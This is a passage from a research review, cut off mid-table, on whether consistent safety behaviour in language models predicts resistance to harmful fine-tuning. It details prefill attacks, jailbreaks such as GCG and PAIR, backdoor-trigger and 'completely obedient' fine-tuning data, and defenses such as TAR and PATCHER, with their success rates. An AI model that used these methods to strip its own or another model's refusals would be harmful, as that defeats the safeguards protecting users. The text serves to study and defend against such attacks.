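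Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning on 64 examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8B counterpart. The researchers tried jailbreak-tuning on only one of the larger models, Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3-8B.

Post-training had opposite effects in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. As described earlier, post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than base models after malicious attacks. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, and its base version averaged 0.84. Post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than base models, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

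The parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain the difference. After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15 percent of harmful requests, compared with 9 percent for its base version, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base version both refused 10 percent, but the Instruct model gave slightly better harmful answers, probably because it was better at following instructions. The post-trained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters had an advantage over its base version mostly because its answers were of lower quality, not because it refused more often.

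Small models can look resistant because they are worse at producing harmful answers. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, yet they refused at similar rates, 12 and 10 percent, so the gap came mainly from the quality of their answers. If larger models also happened to be less consistent, consistency could seem to predict resistance when the difference was only due to size. Studies testing whether consistency predicts resistance should therefore report refusals separately from answer quality.

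The choice of judge also affects the score. When the researchers replaced their main judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a smaller model trained to give StrongREJECT scores, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore count this model as broken with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but not with the smaller model.

### The record of defenses

Defenses have often looked stronger in their developers' tests than in later ones. *TamperBench* cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred steps.

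Most of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did little better than the original. One defense, CRL, trains a model to represent harmful prompts in a way that makes detailed answers difficult. It reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks stayed at 0.85.

TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training, had a larger effect. It reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, and the attacked model refused 38 percent of harmful requests instead of 10 percent. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Part of this gap was because the TAR model often failed to give its answer as a letter, but it still scored only 24 percent with a judge that ignored the format.

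The researchers also applied seven defenses to three models themselves. Two of the defenses reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 40 percent to less than 10 percent, but average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Four others changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The seventh, TAR, reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not change it on the other two models.

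A newer defense, PATCHER, simulates longer attacks than earlier methods. As *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explains, the developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several hundred steps and records the resulting change in the weights, δ. The developer then trains the original weights, θ, to minimize

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

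where L is the error on safe responses and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards weights that stay safe after the simulated attack, and the second rewards weights that are safe without it. Reusing the same δ for many training steps makes the longer simulation affordable.

The researchers compared PATCHER with ordinary safety training and three other defenses on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Booster trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning has as little effect as possible, and Vaccine trains it to tolerate disturbances in its internal activations. The table gives the ASR, in percent, on one collection of harmful requests. The first two columns show results after full-weight fine-tuning, with harmful data either from the same source as PATCHER's simulated attacks or from a different one. The last three are for jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning.

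| Training method | Fine-tuning, same source | Fine-tuning, different source | GCG jailbreak | ICA jailbreak | PAIR jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 71.4 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 12.0 | 95.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 77.7 | 44.0 | 9.0 | 85.5 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 52.5 | 99.5 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 97.0 | 67.5 | 40.5 | 100.0 |

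How well a defense appears to work depends heavily on the test. In a comparison that PATCHER's developers ran themselves on a small model, PATCHER's large advantage nearly disappeared when the harmful data came from a different source, and it was smaller when the attacker used more data. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in that comparison, but in *TamperBench* it made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less harmful after malicious attacks.

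In the same table, versions of the model that resisted fine-tuning better also tended to resist jailbreaks better. The rank correlation between the first column and each jailbreak column is 0.8 for GCG and ICA and 0.9 for PAIR. With only five versions, however, a correlation of at least 0.8 would occur by chance about one time in 15. These figures also measure vulnerability to jailbreaks, not consistency, so they are only indirect evidence that consistency predicts robustness to fine-tuning.

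### When every model breaks

Strong attacks can erase even large differences in initial safety. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples. The table shows the ASR before and after the attack, followed by harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 on two collections of requests, HEx-PHI and PROBE-Bench.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Harmfulness after, HEx-PHI | Harmfulness after, PROBE-Bench |
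|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33% | 96.92% | 0.823 | 0.329 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.35% | 97.27% | 0.818 | 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.05% | 96.92% | 0.837 | 0.312 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.00% | 96.27% | 0.828 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.72% | 96.91% | 0.825 | 0.375 |

Before the attack, the ASRs differed by up to 8.4 percentage points. Afterwards they differed by only 1 point, which is less than the 1.3-point uncertainty reported for some of them. Ranking these models by ASR after the attack would therefore be mostly guesswork. Some models may still have broken much earlier in training than others.

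Goel and colleagues also developed a defense that kept the ASR between 2 and 9 percent. It penalizes risky changes during fine-tuning, so it can protect a model only if the developer controls the fine-tuning. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them without the penalty.

Saturation limits how well any score can predict the outcome. Suppose a consistency score tracked true resistance perfectly. If the errors in measuring resistance are random, the highest correlation a large study could expect to find is

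√(share of the variation in measured resistance that reflects real differences).

If half of the variation in harmfulness scores between models is real, the limit on their correlation with consistency is 0.71, and if only a tenth is real, the limit is 0.32. In *TamperBench*, the averages of the undefended 7-to-8-billion-parameter models are within 0.03 of one another, so even small errors could account for much of the variation. Fine-tuning can also make measurement less precise. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same models repeatedly, harmfulness scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. A weak correlation between consistency and harmfulness after a strong attack would therefore not show that consistency is unrelated to the resources an attack requires.

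A different set of test requests may reveal larger differences between models. After Goel and colleagues attacked the models, harmfulness scores differed between models by only 0.019 on HEx-PHI but by 0.108 on PROBE-Bench. The researchers report no uncertainties for these scores, so the ranking on PROBE-Bench may not be reliable.

### Weaker attacks

A weaker attack can also separate defended models that score almost the same under a stronger one. *TamperBench* includes a test with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data, and tunes the settings of two defenses to resist it. With Booster, the harmfulness score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. With a variant of TAR, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended version of the three models scored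 at least 0.82.

It is less clear that the weak attack separates undefended models. The researchers compared tuned defenses with the same defenses at default settings, and they do not specify whether the starting scores of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.39 are for undefended models or models with default defenses. If the models were undefended, their scores differed by up to 0.17 under the weak attack, far more than the 0.03 range under strong attacks. If they had default defenses, the differences may only reflect how well the default settings suited each model.

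An attack can also be so weak that every model stays safe, which makes the models as hard to rank as when every model breaks. Testing each model at several attack strengths would avoid both problems and show roughly the strength at which it passes the threshold.

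## Why can a little fine-tuning remove safety behavior?

A little fine-tuning can remove safety behavior partly because safety training often changes little more than how a model begins its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and called the problem shallow safety alignment. It matters for the claim that consistency predicts robustness because a model can look fully consistent by beginning every answer to a harmful request with the same refusal, while its safety depends on those few tokens.

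### Where safety training changes a model

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer to a prompt is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose safety training lowers the first probability from 50 percent to 0.1 percent but leaves the second at 80 percent. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 40 percent to 0.08 percent, and the model looks safe. But if something else supplies the first token, the model will still complete the harmful answer 80 percent of the time.

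To find out where safety training had changed two models, Qi and colleagues compared each with its base version on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position in the answer they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL = Σ over tokens v of p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)].

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, and q(v) is the base model's probability. The divergence is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability. If there were only two possible tokens, and the safety-trained model chose the refusing one 98 percent of the time while the base model chose it 20 percent of the time, the divergence would be about 1.48.

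For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

### Supplying the first tokens

Base models become much safer when researchers begin the models' answers with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the 330 requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize", this fell to 14.4 percent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma-7B the three figures were 85.4, 14.1 and 1.0 percent. Neither model had received safety training, so both must have learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety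 training can therefore make a model much safer by teaching it only to begin a refusal.

The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1 percent of its answers with either "I cannot" or "I apologize", and none of its answers were harmful. A prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer, bypasses that opening. Prefilling the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer gave an attack success rate of 42.1 percent, and prefilling 40 tokens gave 57.0 percent. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that prefills still work against all major open-weight models, including newer ones, although some reasoning models resist generic prefills.

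### How harmful fine-tuning changes the first tokens

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training answers. The loss for a token is −log of its probability, so unlikely tokens have a high loss and generally produce a large gradient, which determines how the weights change. A safety-trained model gives very low probability to the opening tokens of a harmful answer, but fairly high probability to the later tokens once the answer has begun. Harmful fine-tuning therefore changes the probabilities of the opening tokens most.

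When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's token probabilities moved furthest from their original values there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent before fine-tuning to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

Harmless fine-tuning also produced large gradients at the first tokens. When the researchers trained the model to summarize dialogues, the attack success rate reached 22.1 percent after 10 steps, but only 25.5 percent after more than 600. They suggest that the original model had learned to open ordinary answers with stock phrases, whereas the new training answers began with the content. They hypothesize that correcting these openings also disrupted the refusals.

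### Training a model to recover

One remedy is to train the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. For a harmful request x with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, Qi and colleagues minimized

α · [−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) · [−log π(y′ | x′)],

averaged over the training examples. Here π is the model's probability for a whole answer, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's answer to it. The first term teaches recovery, and the second preserves ordinary behavior. The researchers set α to 0.2. They set k to 0 half the time, which gives ordinary refusal training, and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100.

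They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent with 5-token prefills and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent with 40-token prefills. Against GCG, an automated jailbreak that optimizes text added to the request, it fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent on the same collection of requests. The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. Usefulness fell slightly, with Llama's answers beating another model's in 49.5 percent of comparisons, down from 51.8 percent.

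Recovery training gave much weaker protection against harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 55.2 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for the model without recovery training. The model with recovery training was still unsafe, since it answered more than half of the harmful requests.

### Restraining change in the first tokens

If harmful fine-tuning works mainly by changing the first tokens, then preventing that change should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues tested this by replacing the ordinary fine-tuning loss with

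Σ over positions t of −(2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log[π(y_t) / π₀(y_t)]).

π(y_t) is the current model's probability for token t of a training answer, given everything before it, and π₀(y_t) is the original model's. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. The parameter β_t sets how strongly the loss limits change at position t.

The gradient at each token is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 2σ(β_t · log[π₀(y_t) / π(y_t)]), where π₀ is the original model and π is the model being fine-tuned. This multiplier is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. If a token has become ten times as likely, the multiplier is about 0.02 for β_t = 2 and about 0.89 for β_t = 0.1. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the later tokens could change almost freely.

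The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, of Llama-2-7B-Chat after different kinds of fine-tuning. The identity data trained the model to present itself as completely obedient, and the backdoor data trained it to comply only when a secret phrase appeared in the request.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, after recovery training | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
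| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 53.9 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, phrase present | 90.9 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Math problems | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Recovery training worked well against harmless fine-tuning but poorly against the three attacks. The constrained loss worked well against both, and the model could still learn most of what it would otherwise have learned from the harmless data. On math problems, for example, its accuracy rose from 25.5 percent before fine-tuning to 37.4 percent with the constrained loss, compared with 41.7 percent with the ordinary one.

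Varying the constraint showed that the first tokens matter most. With β_t = 0.1 at every position, the ASR after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 86.2 percent, almost as high as with the ordinary loss. With β_t = 2 at every position, the ASR was 0.5 percent, but accuracy after training on math problems was only 2.1 percent. The results also depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warmup, the ASR with the constrained loss was 29.1 percent for harmful examples and 69.6 percent for the identity data.

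The constrained loss supports the first-token explanation, but it does not make an open-weight model more tamper-resistant. Like the penalty that Goel and colleagues developed, it works only if the defender runs the fine-tuning.

### Why safety training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues attribute shallowness to the responses used in safety training. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful content and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

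Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives its later tokens high probability, so there is little left to learn. In ordinary training, the gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score (before the model converts scores into probabilities) has size 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. The gradient is 0.9 when p is 0.1, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that safety training stays shallow if the later probabilities are close to 1. In two base Llama models, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled around 0.5, well below 1, so in practice the gradient shrinks but does not vanish.

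Bach and colleagues instead attribute the weak signal partly to position. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient and leaves safety training incomplete at those tokens. If position were the main obstacle, a late refusal should be hard to learn even when it is unexpected, but Qi and colleagues taught one with only 256 harmful requests. This favors predictability over position as the main cause, although both may contribute.

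Bach and colleagues look for incomplete learning by finding tokens that the base model favors more than the safety-trained one does. Finding such tokens is weak evidence, because probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ must each favor some tokens. Their stronger evidence is that penalizing these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answers cut the ASR under short prefills from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. Additional training based on the same idea reduced the ASR under longer prefills in all four models they tested, for example from 96.1 to 16.4 percent in Qwen3-8B.

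Extending refusal further into the answer solves only part of the problem. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, and two safety-trained models then continued harmfully more than 75 percent of the time. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings reduced the attack success rate to 3.8 percent for openings of 25 tokens, but the rate was still 18.4 percent when passages of that length appeared in the middle of an answer. Training on passages at varying positions reduced the mid-answer rate to 2.7 percent. A model therefore needs to be able to resume refusing from any point in its answer.

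Newer training methods show that safety training is often shallow but doesn't have to be. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety decision near the start but replaces the stock refusal with an explicit assessment of the request, which then determines the reply. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method that trains reasoning models to think about safety, the trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to harmful requests. That divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, but not that the change would survive harmful fine-tuning.

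### Other explanations for the fragility

Shallowness describes where in an answer safety training takes effect. Researchers have also traced the fragility of safety behavior to the model's internal activations, the amount of data used to train each behavior, and the geometry of the weights.

Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Strengthening the activations along this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built on this finding by training models to refuse even when the direction was removed at random layers and token positions. This cut the attack success rate by about 95 percent across four model families and six attacks, but they did not study fine-tuning attacks.

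A refusal direction is compatible with shallow alignment, because safety training could act through that direction, mainly at the first few tokens. But it also suggests a separate weakness, because even a model that had learned to recover from harmful openings might stop refusing if fine-tuning suppressed the direction throughout an answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, cautions that studies have found such localized refusal mechanisms only in particular models and settings. These studies do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

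Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the fragility of safety behavior to the amount of data used at each stage of training. They call a model elastic if a little further training returns it close to its state before safety training. Their theory treats training as compressing several datasets together. It implies that training on new data changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would change about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes a particular distribution of data and a model trained on all the datasets jointly, whereas developers train in stages, so these ratios don't reliably predict what happens in real models.

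Ji and colleagues also saved models at three stages of fine-tuning and trained each on the answers of the others. Training a later model on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, but some gaps were tiny (0.1719 versus 0.1721), and a lower loss is only an indirect sign that the change is easier. In a second set of experiments, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

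Elasticity and shallow alignment imply different remedies. Qi and colleagues found that more varied safety training, including recoveries from harmful openings, made a model somewhat more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, whereas Ji and colleagues found that more safety training of the same kind made models lose their safety behavior faster. Both could be right if the kind of training matters more than the amount. But elasticity alone does not explain why restraining the first five tokens protects a model so well. A return to the base model also does not explain the full effect of harmful fine-tuning, because Llama-2-7B-Chat ended with an attack success rate of 88.9 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the base model. Some of that gap may reflect the base model's poorer ability to follow instructions.

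Elasticity is also a reason to doubt that consistency predicts resistance to harmful fine-tuning. If developers make models consistent through large amounts of ordinary safety training, the most consistent models might lose their safety behavior fastest.

The geometric explanation is that a safety-trained model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weight space in which small changes leave it safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took this idea from Peng and colleagues and tested it in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far the weights moved in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would take them. As this distance grew from 0 to 6, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1, as if the model had crossed the edge of the basin.

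The existence of a safety basin is compatible with shallow alignment, because the refusing first tokens could be what fails at the basin's edge. A small amount of harmful fine-tuning would then succeed because it moves the weights toward the edge quickly, or because the edge is close. A tester could estimate the basin's width by perturbing the weights. This width differs from how far safety extends along an answer, and a model could be strong in one and weak in the other.

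### Consistency across prompts and along the answer

Researchers can test consistency across prompts by rewording the request or changing its context, then letting the model write its own opening. To test consistency along the answer, they keep the request the same, supply a harmful opening or passage, and check whether the model returns to refusing. Lyu and colleagues use "autoregressive consistency" to mean nearly the opposite, a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun.

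Testing a model on paraphrased requests may reveal almost nothing about how it continues after an opening that isn't a refusal. If a model opens with a refusal 99.9 percent of the time, a test with ten wordings of each of 100 harmful requests will produce about one answer that opens any other way. The model will score almost perfectly whether or not it could recover from a harmful opening. Recovery training nearly eliminated Llama-2-7B-Chat's vulnerability to prefills, yet a paraphrase test might barely distinguish the original model from the retrained one.

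Prefills test depth more directly and still take little effort, because the tester only needs to control the start of the answer. The tester should report the share of requests that the model still refuses at each prefill length, not just how much that share varies, and should also place harmful passages later in the answer.

It is less clear that consistency after a prefill would predict resistance to harmful fine-tuning. In favor of the idea, recovery training improved both in Llama-2-7B-Chat, although the gain against fine-tuning was much smaller. A comparison between models is less encouraging. Bach and colleagues measured the ASR of four models under prefills and, separately, their harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data:

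| Model | ASR under prefills | Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 10.7% |

Qwen3-8B was the most vulnerable to prefills but the least harmful after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between the two measures across the four models is −0.2. Four models are far too few to rule out a relationship, and fine-tuning on harmless data is a different test from a deliberate attack. Still, even if an improvement protects one model against both prefills and fine-tuning, a score based on prefills may not correctly rank different models by their robustness to fine-tuning.

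## Why might consistency go with resistance, and why might it not?

A consistent model might resist harmful fine-tuning because both properties come from a firmly established character. This argument builds on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues and has five premises:

- Language models learn many personas in pretraining.
- Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.
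- Harmful fine-tuning shifts weight from the Assistant to another persona.
- A firmly selected Assistant takes more contrary evidence to displace.
- Consistent behavior is a sign of firm selection.

Researchers have good evidence that models learn many personas and that post-training favors one of them, and some evidence that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model toward another. They have almost no direct evidence that a firmly established persona is harder to displace, or that consistency indicates how firmly a persona is established.

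### Selecting a character

In the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives a language model a probability distribution over the characters the Assistant might be. Each post-training example then raises the probability of characters who would give that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is still a distribution, and a prompt can shift it further. The persona selection model therefore doesn't imply that the Assistant is a single coherent character who behaves the same way in every context.

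In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for these characters inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles and averaged its internal activations for each role. The main dimension along which roles differed ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to characters like consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end of this dimension, but nearer the middle of the other dimensions. The dimensions were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, so post-training probably did not create them. However, the base model was reading text written by the post-trained version, so this shows that it distinguishes the characters but leaves open whether it would produce them unprompted.

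Post-training may not firmly select the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues conclude that it "only loosely tethers" models to that persona. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about how the model itself works, moved the model's activations away from the Assistant and sometimes led to harmful answers.

It is also unclear whether refusal is part of the selected character. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which a small share of internal features appeared only in post-trained models, and these often related to refusal. If post-training builds refusal partly as a separate mechanism, an attacker could remove that mechanism without replacing the Assistant character. The persona argument would then apply better to emergent misalignment than to loss of refusal.

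### Shifting weight to another character

The best evidence that harmful fine-tuning changes the character a model plays comes from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o. They found an internal feature that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature increased the misalignment, and weakening it reduced the misalignment.

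Harmless training can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model was trained to use archaic bird names. It then began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. A change in the model's character explains this better than a change in what it knows about birds.

One reader of the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results too. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, so if training on it had not made models malicious, that could also have counted as support. A co-author replied that the training examples insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which fits malice or sarcasm better than good intentions. The reader conceded that the bird names were harder to explain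 away. The objection is still a good reason to trust predictions made before an experiment more than explanations made afterwards.

Harmful fine-tuning may also do more than switch characters. Costa and Vicente argue that it damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which prompting a model to play an evil character did not reproduce a pattern seen after harmful fine-tuning. This result counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character.

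Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without giving it an evil character. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training a model to present itself as completely obedient removed most of its refusals.

### How much evidence displaces a character

Another reader of the post suggested asking how many bits of evidence it would take to change a model's view of a character. Suppose the only candidates are the Assistant and a harmful rival. Let L be the base-2 logarithm of the odds in the Assistant's favor, and let e be the evidence, in bits, that each harmful training example provides for the rival. The number of examples needed to make the two equally probable is

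n = L / e.

If the Assistant starts out 1,000 times as probable as the rival, L is about 10 bits. If it starts out a million times as probable, L is about 20 bits. When the rival is twice as likely as the Assistant to give each harmful answer, e is 1 bit, so the attack needs about 10 examples in the first case and 20 in the second. In this sense, a more firmly selected character should be harder to displace.

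However, e also depends on how reliably the Assistant refuses. Suppose the rival always gives the harmful answer. If the Assistant would give it one time in four, each example provides 2 bits of evidence, and displacing an Assistant with L = 10 takes five examples. If the Assistant would give it one time in 1,000, each example provides about 10 bits, and one is enough. For the same starting odds, a character that refuses more reliably is displaced sooner, because a harmful answer is stronger evidence that the model is not playing that character. High starting odds and reliable refusal both make a model look consistent, but high starting odds increase n and reliable refusal reduces it.

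Real fine-tuning does not follow this formula exactly. The reader who proposed counting bits noted that fine-tuning usually gives each new document more weight than a pretraining document had. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as an update on evidence. In one of their tests, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one. When the model continued the message, it chose the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Across variants of the test, the base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability, so the post-trained model was doing more than predicting what a user would write.

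*TamperBench* compares base and post-trained models. This is the closest existing test of whether selection makes a model harder to break, because post-training selects the Assistant. The results were opposite for the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and they measure harmfulness after an attack rather than the number of examples needed to break the model, so they neither support nor refute the premise.

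### A single point of failure

If one character governs a model's behavior in every context, replacing that character changes all of that behavior. An attacker would not need separate data for medical questions, coding and roleplay. Emergent misalignment looks like this kind of failure. A less consistent model might rely on several partly separate sources of refusal, and an attack on one might leave the others working.

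The best reply is that how far damage spreads is separate from how much training it takes to cause it. Displacing a firmly selected character could take thousands of examples, even if the model then fails everywhere. Inconsistent models may also lack separate defenses against each kind of harm. In *Shadow Alignment*, the damage spread beyond the kinds of harm in the training data, so broad failure may be common whether or not a model is consistent.

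The objection is strongest when an attack counts as successful only if it makes the model harmful in many ways. An attacker might then need only one kind of data against a model with a single character, but several kinds against a model with separate defenses. For consistency to go with resistance, displacing a firm character would have to take enough extra training to outweigh this advantage.

### Prompts and weights

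Stability across prompts does not guarantee stability under fine-tuning. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, points out that someone who can modify a model is strictly more powerful than someone who can only choose its input. The space of possible weight changes also often has about 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input space. Even a model that refused under every possible prompt could start complying after a small change to its weights.

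The best argument that consistency goes with resistance is that prompts and fine-tuning may act through the same internal mechanisms. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Both prompts and training data can shift a model along these directions. If harmful fine-tuning mainly moves a model along a direction that persona prompts also affect, the model's response to those prompts might help predict how well it resists the fine-tuning.

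There is also a mathematical connection. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, an attention step combines information from the context, and a small neural network then processes the result. Let W be the first weight matrix of that network. For a given token, let a be the output of attention without the context, and a + d the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding the context has the same effect on the network's output as replacing W with W + M, where

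M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This holds because (W + M)a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d). M has rank 1, so it has the same form as a LoRA correction of the smallest possible rank. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformer blocks, where the context also changes some of the network's other parameters. In this sense, a tester who changes the prompt is also testing certain small changes to the weights.

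But M depends on a and d, which differ from token to token. For another token with attention output b, the same M adds Wd multiplied by (a·b)/‖a‖², which is generally not what the context would have added there. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes a single change to the weights that applies to every token of every prompt, and the attacker's data pushes that change toward compliance. A consistency test therefore samples some weight changes but may miss the harmful ones. Dherin and colleagues' experiments used models learning simple linear functions, so they do not show whether the changes that ordinary prompts produce in a chat model resemble those of harmful fine-tuning.

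Comparisons of actual attacks give the reply limited support. On nine off-the-shelf models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of their main prompt attacks, but tampering success did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a multi-turn prompt attack. One of the nine models had been trained to comply with harmful requests, and such an outlier can strengthen a correlation in a small sample.

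### Narrow behavior

A model may also be consistent because it has a narrow range of behavior. A small model that cannot play a convincing villain will answer in much the same way whether or not it is prompted to play one. Its refusals will look stable across personas, but only because the prompts failed to change its persona. This stability is weak evidence that the model will resist harmful fine-tuning, which could teach it the behavior that the prompts failed to produce.

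A tester can check for this by measuring role-play separately from refusal. Lu and colleagues had a judge sort responses by whether the model fully adopted a role, adopted some of its traits while still identifying as an AI, or did not adopt it. A tester could use the same categories and score consistency only on personas the model clearly adopts. A model that takes on a villain's voice but still refuses the villain's requests gives better evidence of stable values than one that ignores the role.

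This check does not fully answer the objection, because a model can have a wide range of voices and still produce refusals from a fixed template. A narrow range could also sometimes be protective. If the model learned few harmful characters in pretraining, fine-tuning might have to build one rather than select one. A consistency score alone cannot distinguish a model that lacks such characters from one that merely does not adopt them when prompted.

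### An illustration with refusal margins

A refusal margin is how strongly a model leans toward refusing rather than complying in a given context. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a model refuses when its margin is positive, and fine-tuning lowers every margin by 2.5.

| Model | Context | Margin before | Margin after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
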